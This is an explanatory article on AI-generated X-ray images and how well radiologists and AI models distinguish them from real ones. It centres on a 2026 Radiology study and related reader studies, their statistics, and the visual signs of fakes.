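# AI-generated X-rays that radiologists cannot reliably tell from real ones

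## What was reported, and what an AI-generated X-ray is

An AI-generated X-ray is an image that an AI model has made to look like a real X-ray, either from scratch or by altering a real one. Press reports usually call it a deepfake. On 24 March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* testing how well doctors recognise such images. Ten of the 17 radiologists went through a set of X-rays, half of them fake, without noticing that AI had made any of them. Once the radiologists knew that fakes were present, they sorted about 75% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which owns the journal, announced the results in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

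Much of the coverage followed in April, so the study is sometimes given that date. RSNA (2026) released a podcast with two of the authors on 7 April, and Blum covered the study for health journalists the same month in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*. Tordjman and colleagues ran the experiment earlier, between April and August 2025, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

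The study also covered more than faked fractures. The ChatGPT images showed chests, spines and limbs, only some of them with broken bones, and a separate set showed only chests. The authors warned of fraud, which Gizmodo put at the front of its story, but did not measure it. Tordjman spoke of a risk of fraudulent litigation if a fabricated fracture could pass for a real one, and named fake insurance claims as another concern.

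The problem of AI-generated X-rays is often confused with that of AI programs misreading genuine ones. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a test in which GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, named findings that were absent from the image 258 times in 412 responses. An AI-generated X-ray can mislead even when it is read correctly, because it can show an injury that nobody has.

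### A real X-ray and its file

To take an X-ray, a machine sends a short burst of radiation through the body onto a flat detector. Bone stops much of the radiation, muscle and fat stop less, and the air in the lungs stops very little. The detector records what gets through, and by convention the places that received least come out white. The result is a projection, something like a shadow. Everything along the path of the beam lands on the same spot, so in a chest X-ray the ribs, the heart, the blood vessels and the spine all lie on top of one another. The direction of the beam changes the picture too. In the usual standing view it enters through the back and the detector is in front of the chest. Patients who cannot stand often get the reverse, and their hearts then look larger than they are. (A CT scanner also uses X-rays, but it measures from many angles and computes cross-sections, which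 together make a three-dimensional image.)

A fracture typically shows as a thin dark line across the white bone, because the beam passes through less bone at the gap. A break or small step in the cortex is often a better sign. The cortex is the bone's dense outer shell, which appears as a bright edge along each side. Where fragments overlap, the line can be white instead. A crack at an awkward angle to the beam may not show at all, so radiographers normally image a suspected fracture from at least two directions.

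The machine saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which also holds data on the patient, the machine and the time. The file then goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, describe a PACS as a network around a central server that receives images from the machines, stores them in a database and retrieves them for the radiologists.

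Insurers, lawyers and journal editors often receive a JPG on a phone, a screenshot or a page in a PDF rather than the original file. These copies keep the look of the X-ray but lose much of the other data. An ordinary JPG can hold 256 shades of grey. The original mammograms used in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) had a depth of 16 bits, enough for 65,536 shades, and measured up to 4096 by 3328 pixels.

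The data about patient and machine usually disappear as well, sometimes for good reasons. For *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), a test of newer AI models, Wang, Wang and colleagues took real chest X-rays from their hospital's PACS, removed names, record numbers and dates of birth, and exported the images as JPG files. The AI models produced PNG files, another common picture format. A bare picture file is therefore weak evidence either way, because real X-rays are often saved in that form and chatbots also generate fake ones in it.

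### How researchers score the doctors

Nearly all the evidence on whether people can spot these images comes from reader studies, in which doctors judge a fixed set of images and the researchers know which are real. Suppose a radiologist gets 100 X-rays, 50 real and 50 AI-generated, and correctly labels 30 of the fakes and 45 of the real ones.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of AI-generated images correctly called AI-generated: 30 of 50, or 60%.
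- **Specificity** is the share of real images correctly called real: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- A **false alarm** is a real image called AI-generated. There are five.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all images sorted correctly: 75 of 100, or 75%.

A colleague who catches 45 of the fakes but clears only 30 of the real images is also 75% accurate, but raises 20 false alarms where the first radiologist raised five. The accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to a claimant with a real broken wrist. Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. Someone who called everything real would score 50% on this set, and 99% on a set in which one image in a hundred was fake.

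### Adversarial networks, 2017 to 2022

The AI model that makes an image is called its generator. In the early experiments on doctors, the generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. One network turns random numbers, or in some versions an existing image, into a new image. The other, the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and outputs a probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and adjusts the first network so that the discriminator rates its images as real more often. Over many thousands of rounds, the flaws that the discriminator can detect shrink. The developers then discard the discriminator and keep the first network.

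Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017), in *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks?*, tested whether radiologists could tell real from generated lung nodules, small spots in the lung that may or may not be cancer. They showed two radiologists grids of 36 nodules, some cut out of real CT scans and some generated. The more experienced radiologist took some generated nodules for real in 67% of the experiments, and the other did so in all of them. But the second radiologist seems to have mostly answered "real", since they also recognised about 94% of the real nodules, against 59% for the first. The experiment showed little more than that generated nodules could pass for real, because it had only two readers and the generated images were 56 by 56 pixels with no surrounding anatomy.

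In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues altered real CT scans. Their GAN redrew only a small block of the lung, with or without a tumour, and left the rest of the scan as it was. Three radiologists then diagnosed 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. They found cancer in 99% of the cases where the researchers had added it, and declared 94% of the patients healthy where the researchers had removed it. After learning of the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. These percentages are hard to compare with those of other studies, because the radiologists were making diagnoses, not sorting real scans from fake. Even so, the warning helped little when most of the image was genuine, particularly with removed tumours, where there was nothing left to look at.

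The 2021 experiment by Zhou and colleagues used mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. A GAN had again inserted or removed signs of cancer. Five breast radiologists judged 436 images, half of them fake, and spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. This range is their sensitivity, though it is sometimes reported as their accuracy. Their accuracy, which also counts the real images, ranged from 53% to 82%. One radiologist, with 12 years of experience, recognised nearly every real mammogram but only 35% of the fakes, for an accuracy of 67%. An image this radiologist called fake was therefore very likely to be fake, but many of the images they called real were also fake.

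*DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues, 2022) describes whole knee X-rays generated by GANs trained on 5,556 real images. The researchers showed 30 real and 30 generated knees to ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons, who told them apart with an average accuracy of 61%, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 63%. The fakes varied widely in quality, with one fooling 86% of the experts and another fooling none. The images were only 210 by 210 pixels, which left little fine detail to go by. Because privacy law makes real patient images hard to share, the researchers wanted a substitute that anyone could use, and they offered 320,000 generated X-rays to other scientists.

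### Diffusion models and RoentGen

By then another technique, the diffusion model, was taking over. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to a real image, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy image and a text describing the original. Training reduces the average squared difference between the estimated and true noise over a large collection of images. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of dozens of steps, with the network using the text for every estimate. The resulting image fits the text but is not a restored version of any real image.

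RoentGen, the generator behind the chest-only images in Tordjman's study, works this way. Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues built it at Stanford (*RoentGen*, 2022) by retraining Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and the radiologists' written conclusions. Users could ask for a finding in ordinary radiological language and specify its size and side. In Stanford Medicine's *AI steps into the looking glass with synthetic data*, Curtis Langlotz, one of the developers, gave the example "Moderate bilateral pleural effusion and mild pulmonary edema", meaning fluid around both lungs and some within them. The model also learned the convention that the patient's right side appears on the left of the image.

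The purpose was again to make up for scarce data. Disease-detecting software needs many labelled X-rays, and when Chambon and colleagues trained such software on both real and generated images, its performance improved by 5%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists diffusion models developed since RoentGen for CT scans and retinal images, and one that covers several types of image, including X-rays and MRI.

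One of the Stanford tests shows how much the retraining helped. The researchers requested chest X-rays with particular diseases and ran the results through a program that classifies X-rays. On images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion, the program scored an AUROC of 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On images from a retrained version, it scored 0.81. So in 2022 an off-the-shelf image generator was useless for this purpose. Making a convincing chest X-ray required tens of thousands of real ones with their reports, a cluster of 64 specialised processors, and people who knew how to use them. The resulting model could generate only chest images.

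### Chatbots, 2025

None of that was necessary for the ChatGPT images in Tordjman's study, which came from GPT-4o, a general chatbot model from OpenAI that also produces pictures. It builds an image much as it builds a reply, piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and from what it has already produced. OpenAI had trained it on many kinds of images and text, and it turned out to be able to draw plausible X-rays of hands, necks, lower backs and feet. heise online's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images* reports the researchers' view that a simple text prompt is now enough to invent a broken bone or a tumour that deceives experts.

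According to Blum, 76% of the doctors in the study had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, which may partly explain why so few raised the possibility unprompted.

Models newer than GPT-4o can also do image-conditioned generation, in which the user supplies a real X-ray and a text description, and the model makes a new image from both. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tried this with newer models from OpenAI and Google, starting with normal chest X-rays and asking the models to add signs of disease. Radiologists recognized these images as fake less often than images the same models had made from text alone, probably because much of the real X-ray's anatomy and grain carries over into the fake.

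## How the radiologists and AI models were tested, and how they did

The 17 radiologists came from 12 centres in the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Some were residents (doctors still training in the specialty), and the most senior had 40 years of experience. Tordjman and colleagues tested them in three phases. In the first two, the radiologists saw the same 154 X-rays of chests, spines and limbs, 77 of them made by GPT-4o. In the third, they saw 110 chest X-rays, 55 of them made by RoentGen. The other images were real.

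### Phase 1: nobody mentions fakes

At first, the researchers did not tell the radiologists what the study was about. The radiologists rated the technical quality of each of the 154 images and gave a diagnosis. The questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything odd only at the end, according to Rheumatology Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists*. *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in the urgent-care journal JUCM, gives the wording as "Did you notice anything unusual about these images?" Seven of the 17 radiologists replied that some of the images came from AI.

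The diagnoses were correct for 91.3% of the real images and 92.4% of the fakes. A fake has no patient behind it, so a correct diagnosis means naming the condition that GPT-4o had drawn. The invented findings were evidently as easy to read as the real ones. For an insurer, a radiologist's report on a submitted X-ray is therefore hardly evidence that the X-ray is genuine, because a competent radiologist would write the same report about a good fake.

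### What the 41% means

Much of the coverage led with the figure of 41%, which is the share of radiologists (seven out of 17) who brought up AI. It doesn't measure their accuracy, because nobody sorted the images into real and fake in phase 1. A radiologist who suspected a single image would count the same as one who suspected fifty.

Some reports wrongly presented the 41% figure as an accuracy. AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, announced that the radiologists had at first correctly identified only 41% of the fakes. A table in a post on its blog lists 41% as the "overall accuracy" of the uninformed radiologists, although the text of the post correctly mentions seven of 17 people. Half the images were fake, so an accuracy of 41% would be worse than guessing. JUCM made a different mistake, writing that 41% of the radiologists had recognised the AI-generated images as having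 poor technical quality.

The silence of the other ten radiologists doesn't show that they thought the fakes were real, because nobody had asked them. Some may have found certain images strange and blamed the machine, the processing or a bad copy. The news site heise online reported the seven of 17 correctly but also claimed that the rest had considered the fakes authentic.

Seventeen people are also very few for a claim about radiologists in general. Seven of the 17 noticed the fakes unprompted, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 64%. If the 17 were a random sample of all radiologists, the share of the profession who would notice such fakes unprompted could plausibly be anywhere in that range. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reported that most clinicians had failed to spot the fakes, which is true of those in the study but only weakly supported for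 clinicians in general.

Seven of the radiologists mentioned AI. Only four had known what ChatGPT could do, so at least three of the 13 who had not known still suspected AI.

### Phase 2: sorting the same images

The researchers then told the radiologists the purpose of the study and asked them to review the same 154 images again, in random order. This time the radiologists labeled each image real or AI-generated and rated how confident they were.

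The radiologists' average accuracy was 74.8%, with a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 80.4%. A radiologist with exactly these scores would catch about 53 of the 77 fakes and mistake about 15 of the 77 real X-rays for fakes. Such a radiologist would call about 56% of the images real when only half were, a slight tendency to trust the images.

Journalists and the researchers themselves have described these errors in ways that don't fit the numbers. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that one in five AI-generated X-rays "escaped expert detection". The radiologists' sensitivity was 69.1%, so 31% of the fakes escaped, or nearly one in three. One in five is the share of real images that the radiologists wrongly called fake, and the researchers may have confused the two figures. Axios wrote that a quarter of the clinicians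 had missed the fakes even after a warning, mistaking a share of images for a share of people. The headline of a blog post from AI or Not says radiologists "caught 75%" of the fakes, but they caught 69%, and the 75% also includes real images they correctly identified.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger test by Cronshaw and Williams. The 182 radiologists in this test also did better with real images, recognising 83.4% of them and 75% of the AI-generated ones.

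### Differences between the radiologists

Accuracy varied widely among Tordjman's 17 radiologists. The weakest sorted 58% of the 154 images correctly (about 90), and the strongest 92% (about 142). Someone guessing would get about 77 right on average and would reach 90 or more about once in 45 attempts, so the weakest reader showed little sign of being able to tell the images apart.

Tordjman and colleagues found no correlation between radiologists' years of experience and their accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because with 17 people a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience. But Cronshaw and Williams also found no effect of experience among their 182 radiologists, as AuntMinnie reports, which makes the finding much more believable. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference in either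 experiment.

Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, were significantly more accurate than the other radiologists in Tordjman's study. In the larger experiment, radiologists with a relevant specialist interest classified 80.7% of the images correctly, against 76.9% for the rest. That advantage is too small to justify relying on an opinion just because it came from the right kind of specialist.

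The task may not require medical training. Katie Palmer, a reporter at the health news site STAT who is not a radiologist, scored about 75% on a quiz that the researchers had published with their images, according to Medical News' *STAT reporter goes up against radiologists to spot deepfake X-rays* (2026). She is only one person, and she may well have known what to look for because she had just written about the study. Still, her score fits the finding that decades of reading X-rays gave the radiologists no visible advantage.

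The radiologists' confidence was no better as a guide to their accuracy. They were wrong about 31% of the fakes and 20% of the real images, but Blum reports that their confidence did not differ between the two. A court or an insurer therefore has little reason to give an expert's verdict more weight because the expert sounds certain.

### Phase 3: chest X-rays from RoentGen

For the last phase the radiologists sorted the 110 chest X-rays, none of which they had seen before. Their average accuracy was 70%.

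The radiologists' average accuracy on these images was 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 78%, according to the abstract, which Neuroscience News printed beneath a copy of RSNA's announcement. The interval indicates how far the 70% might be from the average that a much larger test would give. The announcement said that accuracy "ranged from 62% to 78%", directly after giving the range of individual scores for the ChatGPT images, so a reader would naturally take these figures for the worst and best radiologists' scores. Individual scores normally spread much more widely. For the ChatGPT images, they ran from 58% to 92%, while the confidence interval was 68% to 81%.

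The five-point difference between the two sets may be due to chance. Its P value was .07, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the sets were equally hard, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The result therefore does not establish that RoentGen's images are harder to recognise than GPT-4o's. Even a clearer difference would be hard to attribute to the generators, because one set showed only chests and the other a variety of body parts, and the radiologists saw the chests after a good deal of practice. That practice did not visibly help them with images from a different generator.

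### The four AI models

Tordjman and colleagues gave the same sorting task to four AI models that accept both images and text: GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. For each X-ray, they asked, "Is this radiograph AI-generated or authentic?"

| | 154 images, half by GPT-4o | 110 chest images, half by RoentGen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 75.5% |
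| GPT-5 | 82.5% | between 52% and 89% |
| Radiologists (average) | 74.8% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.1% | between 52% and 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | between 52% and 89% |

For the chest images, RSNA gave only the lowest and highest scores of the four models, 52% and 89%, without naming the models that got them. GPT-4o scored 75.5%, so one of the other three was considerably better than GPT-4o at recognising RoentGen's images, and another scored barely above chance.

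On the first set, the average radiologist scored below the two OpenAI models and above the other two. GPT-4o sorted 131 of the 154 images correctly and GPT-5 sorted 127, a difference too small to rank them. Gemini sorted 87 correctly, which is consistent with guessing because the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy, about 49% to 64%, includes 50%. A model that called nearly every X-ray authentic would also score close to 50%.

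The researchers acknowledged as a limitation that GPT-4o was tested on fake images it had generated itself. This may have given it an advantage, though it still missed some of the fakes. Its accuracy was about ten points lower on RoentGen's images, but with sets of this size that difference is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the chest images may have been harder. GPT-5, which comes from the same company, did almost as well on GPT-4o's images. That could be because the two models are similar, but GPT-5 could also just be a better model than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4 Maverick. The 85% should not be taken as GPT-4o's accuracy on X-rays from an unknown generator.

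The AI models had no equivalent of phase 1. Tordjman and colleagues asked them outright whether each image was AI-generated, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot asked only for a diagnosis would raise that possibility itself. *GazeVaLM* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' eye movements, includes such a step. Six newer AI models, including GPT 5.2 Thinking, first diagnosed the images without being told that any might be fake, then sorted them into real and AI-generated.

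A few of the published scores differ by a percentage point, mostly because of rounding. Gemini scored lowest of the four models, with 56% in the abstract and 57% in RSNA's announcement. The exact figure, 87 out of 154, is 56.49%, which rounds to 56%, but rounding it first to 56.5% and then again gives 57%. The weakest radiologist's accuracy is 58% in the announcement and 59% in Blum, a difference of about one image. Two news reports also misdescribed the tests. Rheumatology Republic wrote that GPT-4o had reached 85% on a separate set of chest X-rays, but the models scored 85% and below on the same 154 images as the radiologists. heise online described the third phase as the test of the AI models, but that phase tested both people and AI models.

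### How the design affected the results

Half of the images were fake, a much higher share than a radiologist would see at work. This made it easier to notice something odd in phase 1, because radiologists had 77 chances to do so and could compare the fakes with each other. A strange texture that seems accidental in one image seems less so by the twentieth. A radiologist who sees a single fake among hundreds of real X-rays has neither advantage, so the share who notice outside the experiment is probably below 41%.

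People who know that some images are fake tend to call an image fake more readily if they expect many fakes, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. So where fakes are rare, radiologists would probably miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. Accuracy would also change, even if they judged images the same way. With one fake in every hundred images, a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 80.4% give an accuracy of 80.3%, higher than in the study, but most of the images they called fake would be real.

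Before the study, the researchers checked the generated images for large artifacts and obvious anatomical errors and removed four, which made the fakes harder to detect than GPT-4o's raw output. The effect in phase 2 was small. If the four had stayed in and every radiologist had caught them, sensitivity would have been 70.6% instead of 69.1%. The effect in phase 1 could have been larger, because one grotesque hand could have made a radiologist suspicious of the whole set, and more than seven radiologists might then have mentioned AI. But a person committing fraud would also discard the obvious failures, so the screened set is more realistic for judging submitted evidence.

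Reusing the images probably helped the radiologists. By phase 2 they had already examined every image closely enough to diagnose it, and those who had become suspicious in phase 1 could look again at the images that had bothered them. Reuse may also have hurt them somewhat, if a radiologist who had diagnosed a fracture was reluctant to decide later that the patient did not exist. The radiologists scored lower on the new images in phase 3, which is consistent with a benefit from the second look but also with several other explanations. Testing them on unseen GPT-4o images would have settled the question, but nobody did this.

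Tordjman and colleagues ran their experiment in mid-2025 and conceded, as Hall reports, that updates to the AI models might remove the flaws that gave some images away. Wang and colleagues, who used newer generators in 2026, measured a sensitivity of only 45.0%, compared with 69.1% in the earlier experiment. Their radiologists also had a higher specificity, 92.4% against 80.4%, so they were more reluctant to call anything fake. A standard statistic, d′ (d-prime), separates the ability to tell two kinds of image apart from the readiness to give one answer or the other. It is 0 for pure guessing and increases with ability. Calculated from the published averages, d′ is about 1.35 for Tordjman's radiologists and 1.31 for Wang's. By this measure, the two groups were about equally good at telling real from fake, and the lower sensitivity came mainly from greater caution. The comparison is rough,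 since Wang and colleagues used only chest X-rays and different readers, but it is a reason not to treat the 45% as proof that the newer images are much more convincing.

### The missing figure for fractures

An insurance adjuster is most likely to worry about fake fractures. The abstract doesn't include the number of images that showed fractures or a separate score for them, and RSNA didn't announce either figure. The 69.1% sensitivity is for all the fake images together, so the sensitivity for fractures alone could be higher or lower. The published examples include three fractures generated by GPT-4o, in a hand, a lower leg and a foot.

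Fake fractures may have been easier to recognise. In the caption to those three examples, the authors suggest that unnaturally clean fracture lines could be a primary clue that an image is AI-generated. The better results of musculoskeletal radiologists, who look at fractures all day, are consistent with this. However, neither observation measures how recognisable the fake fractures were. Tordjman's warning about fraudulent litigation depended on fake fractures passing for real ones, which the overall scores don't establish.

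### The editorial and its critics

*Radiology* published the study together with an editorial by Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna, radiologists in Toronto, under the title *The Democratization of Deceit: Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. According to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, they argued that looking at an image may no longer be enough to verify that it is authentic. They did not regard the study as an indictment of AI. What they wanted was for imaging systems themselves to vouch for the images, so that trust would no longer depend on somebody's eye. (The study's authors proposed invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures for this.)

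The first part of the argument follows from the results, since the average radiologist missed nearly a third of the fakes even after being warned, free to suspect any image, and shown a set full of fakes. The title goes further than the results do. The same radiologists were right about three images in four, and the best of them about nine in ten, so they could still learn something by looking. Zimmer (2026), in *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images*, rightly drew attention to the word "easily" in the researchers' conclusion that radiologists could not easily distinguish the images. The study shows that people find the task hard and make many mistakes, not that they are unable to do it.

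John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who helps oversee the use of AI there, told Zimmer that people "should not be so scared of this". He said hospitals control their images closely from the scanner to the radiologist's screen, and someone able to break in could do more damage more easily by altering the written reports. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic agreed that an attacker could insert fake images but had more effective options. Their reassurance applies only to images inside a hospital's own system. An image that a claimant emails to an insurer or an author submits to a journal may never have been in such a system.

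## Looking for signs of a fake in the image

The radiologists in Tordjman's study also named the features that had made them suspicious. "Deepfake medical images often look too perfect," Tordjman said in the RSNA announcement, which lists overly smooth bones, very straight spines, symmetrical lungs, uniform blood vessels, and fractures with clean lines that often cross only one side of the bone. Hall reports smooth bones with a cortex of even thickness in 47% "of the cases", even grain in 35%, and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30%. But these percentages are very close to eight, six and five of the 17 radiologists, so they are probably the shares who named each sign.

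Such figures show which signs people noticed but don't measure how useful those signs are for spotting fakes. A sign helps only if it appears much more often in fakes than in real X-rays.

### Why real X-rays usually look less tidy

The cortex of a real long bone is thickest around the middle of the shaft and thins towards the joints. Near the ends, the bone contains a mesh of fine struts that appears on an X-ray as a faint, irregular texture. A bone with a cortex of constant width and no visible mesh is therefore odd. But osteoporosis thins the mesh, and saving an X-ray as a small JPG or photographing it off a screen removes fine texture from any bone. An insurance adjuster who receives images by phone will see many real bones that look smooth.

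An X-ray is grainy because radiation reaches the detector at random, so neighbouring pixels differ slightly even behind uniform tissue. These differences are larger relative to the signal where the body lets little radiation through, so an unprocessed chest X-ray is grainier over the spine than over the lungs. An AI model doesn't simulate radiation and may spread the same grain over the whole picture. However, hospital machines reduce noise and adjust contrast before anyone sees the image, and JPG compression removes more of the grain, so a real X-ray can look fairly even too.

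A healthy spine seen from the side curves forward in the neck and lower back and backward in the chest, and few spines are perfectly straight even from the front. But a neck can lose its curve when the patient tucks in the chin, wears a rigid collar or has a muscle spasm, and some healthy people have straight necks. A straight neck is therefore a particularly weak sign of a fake in X-rays taken after car accidents, the kind an insurer might want to check.

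A chest is also asymmetrical. The heart lies mostly on the left, the right half of the diaphragm usually sits a little higher, and the large vessels usually enter the left lung slightly higher than the right. The vessels branch irregularly and taper towards the edge of the lung. When a person stands, gravity makes the lower vessels wider than the upper ones. Lungs that mirror each other, with vessels that look the same throughout, are therefore suspicious. However, a slim young adult who stands straight can have lungs that look very symmetrical at first glance, and lying down evens out the widths of the upper and lower vessels.

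The fracture sign comes from the three fractures in the published GPT-4o images. All three have unusually smooth, clean fracture lines, and the lower-leg fracture breaks the cortex on only one side. When an adult's long bone breaks in a violent accident, the break normally runs through both sides, often with jagged edges, shifted fragments and swelling around it.

Real fractures can also be one-sided. Children's bones are more flexible than adults', so one side may break while the other bends, which is called a greenstick fracture. Stress fractures in runners often start on one side, as do certain thighbone fractures in people who have taken osteoporosis drugs for years. A complete break may be visible on only one edge from some angles, and a hairline crack can look perfectly clean. A one-sided break is therefore more suspicious in an adult who reports a motorcycle crash than in a child who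 fell off a swing. Even in the adult, it only justifies asking for a second view, because nobody has published how often the sign occurs in real and generated fractures.

### Signs that worked and signs that misled

Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, recorded radiologists' reasons along with their answers, so we can see which reasons were good. They showed three radiologists, two of them residents, pairs of chest X-rays and asked which was fake. Half of the fakes came from a GAN and half from RoentGen. The radiologists said they did not know for about 42% of the pairs. When they did choose, they were right 50.4% of the time, which is about chance.

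The radiologists did much better with some groups of images. RoentGen's X-rays of chests without cloudy patches in the lungs often cut off part of the lungs at the edge of the picture, and the radiologists were right about these 80.0% of the time. Its X-rays of chests with normal-sized hearts were often too dark, as if the body had hardly stopped any radiation, and they were right about these 65.9% of the time. They also recognized some fakes by blurry side views and abnormally large white areas. None of these signs is on Tordjman's list, so the useful signs probably depend a great deal on the generator and on what the image shows.

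Other signs misled the radiologists. The two residents mistook real X-rays for fakes because they did not recognise pacemakers, catheters, surgical clips or the hardware from joint surgery. Poor technique made another real X-ray look fake. An amateur is even more likely to make these mistakes, which would harm patients with implants and patients whose X-rays came out badly.

The images in that test were only 256 by 256 pixels, which hid many details. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation* (2021), radiologists sorted real and GAN-generated chest X-rays no better than chance at 128 by 128 pixels, but with 71% accuracy at 512 by 512. The GAN also made more visible mistakes in the larger images, so the extra detail may not explain the whole gain. It is still worth asking for the largest copy available before checking an X-ray.

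### Images from older generators

The larger test by Cronshaw and Williams was an online survey in which 182 radiologists judged 20 AI-generated and ten real images. The images included ultrasound, CT and MRI as well as X-rays of chests and hands. The researchers made the fakes with an old version of Stable Diffusion, retrained on a few images of each type, nearly all of normal anatomy, according to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*. The median radiologist classified 77.8% of the images correctly. Someone who called every image fake would have scored 67%, because two thirds of them were.

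The radiologists classified 91% of the X-rays correctly, compared with 88% of the ultrasound images, 77% of the MRI images and 70% of the CT images. The 30 images covered so many types that the figure for X-rays depends on only a few pictures. But the eight most convincing fakes, which AuntMinnie shows, are all CT or MRI images. The most convincing, a CT of the head, fooled three quarters of the radiologists, while at least 73% of them recognised each fake X-ray. This generator's X-rays of normal hands and chests evidently had flaws that most radiologists could see.

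RoentGen's images were harder to tell from real ones. For *GazeVaLM*, 16 radiologists examined 30 real chest X-rays and 30 that RoentGen had made from the same written reports. Another radiologist had already removed images with gross distortions. The 16 first described what they saw, without knowing that any images were fake. On average ten days later, they sorted the same 60 images into real and fake, knowing that some were fake but not how many, and were right 80.1% of the time. Tordjman's radiologists averaged 70% on RoentGen's images, perhaps because they had not seen them before.

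An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. They spent about 9 seconds on an image when deciding whether it was real and 27 seconds when making a diagnosis. Their eyes rested on each spot for about a quarter of a second in both tasks, so they looked at fewer spots when deciding whether an image was real. This suggests that they judged from a general impression rather than checking the bones, lungs and vessels one by one.

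Their pupils were also smaller when they looked at fakes, by about 17% during the diagnosis and 13% during the sorting. *GazeVaLM* presents this as a marker of whether an image seems authentic. But pupils shrink in bright light, and the paper mentions no attempt to match the brightness of the real and generated images. The fakes may just have been brighter. (The paper is also inconsistent about the number of people measured, with 21 and 18 for the two tasks in one table and 16 everywhere else.)

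Six AI models were less accurate than the radiologists at sorting the same images, scoring from 50.0% (DeepSeek 3.2) to 71.7% (GPT 5.2 Thinking). Their average confidence ratings were still high, between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 4.

### Images from the generators of 2026

The best evidence on whether the signs still appear in images from newer models is a July 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. They collected 320 real chest X-rays, 80 each showing an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung). They then used OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview to make 1,280 fakes showing the same conditions. The models made half of the fakes from text alone and the other half from text plus a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age.

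Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged all 1,600 images one at a time. They knew the patient's supposed age, sex and condition, along with one finding from the original report, but not how many images were fake. Their sensitivity was 45.0% and their specificity was 92.4%, for an average of 68.7%. This average is more informative here than ordinary accuracy, because calling every image fake would have given 80% accuracy.

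The share of fakes they caught depended on both the generator and the method:

| Generator | From text alone | From a real X-ray and text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both together | 56.1% | 34.0% |

The same four people judged all these images, which showed the same conditions in the same numbers, so the differences must come from how the images were made. This is much firmer evidence than a comparison between studies with different readers. A radiologist who had learned to recognise the Google model's text-only images would miss many more of OpenAI's image-conditioned ones.

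A computer comparison gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a neural network extracts from them. Lower values mean more similar sets. The distance from the real X-rays was 118 for gpt-image-2's text-only images and 53 for its image-conditioned ones. For the Google model, the distances were 144 and 105. When the researchers split the real X-rays into two halves, the distance between the halves was 43. A fair baseline would be lower, because smaller sets give higher distances and each half contained only 160 images. The best fakes were therefore not as close to matching the real X-rays as the figures of 53 and 43 suggest.

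The radiologists recognised fake images of pneumothorax most often, catching 55.2% of them, compared with 44.5% for pleural effusion, 41.3% for an enlarged heart and 39.1% for pneumonia. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, only the rate for pneumothorax differed significantly from the rate for an enlarged heart. A pneumothorax shows as a very thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, with no vessels beyond it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble drawing this line and the lung next to it. Fracture lines are also thin and sharp, so they might cause similar trouble, but the study included no fractures.

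### Disagreement between the readers

The four radiologists often caught different fakes. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.31 for the text-only images and 0.13 for the image-conditioned ones. One pair of radiologists agreed slightly less often than expected by chance on some images. A second reader may catch a fake that the first missed, but each additional reader also adds false alarms.

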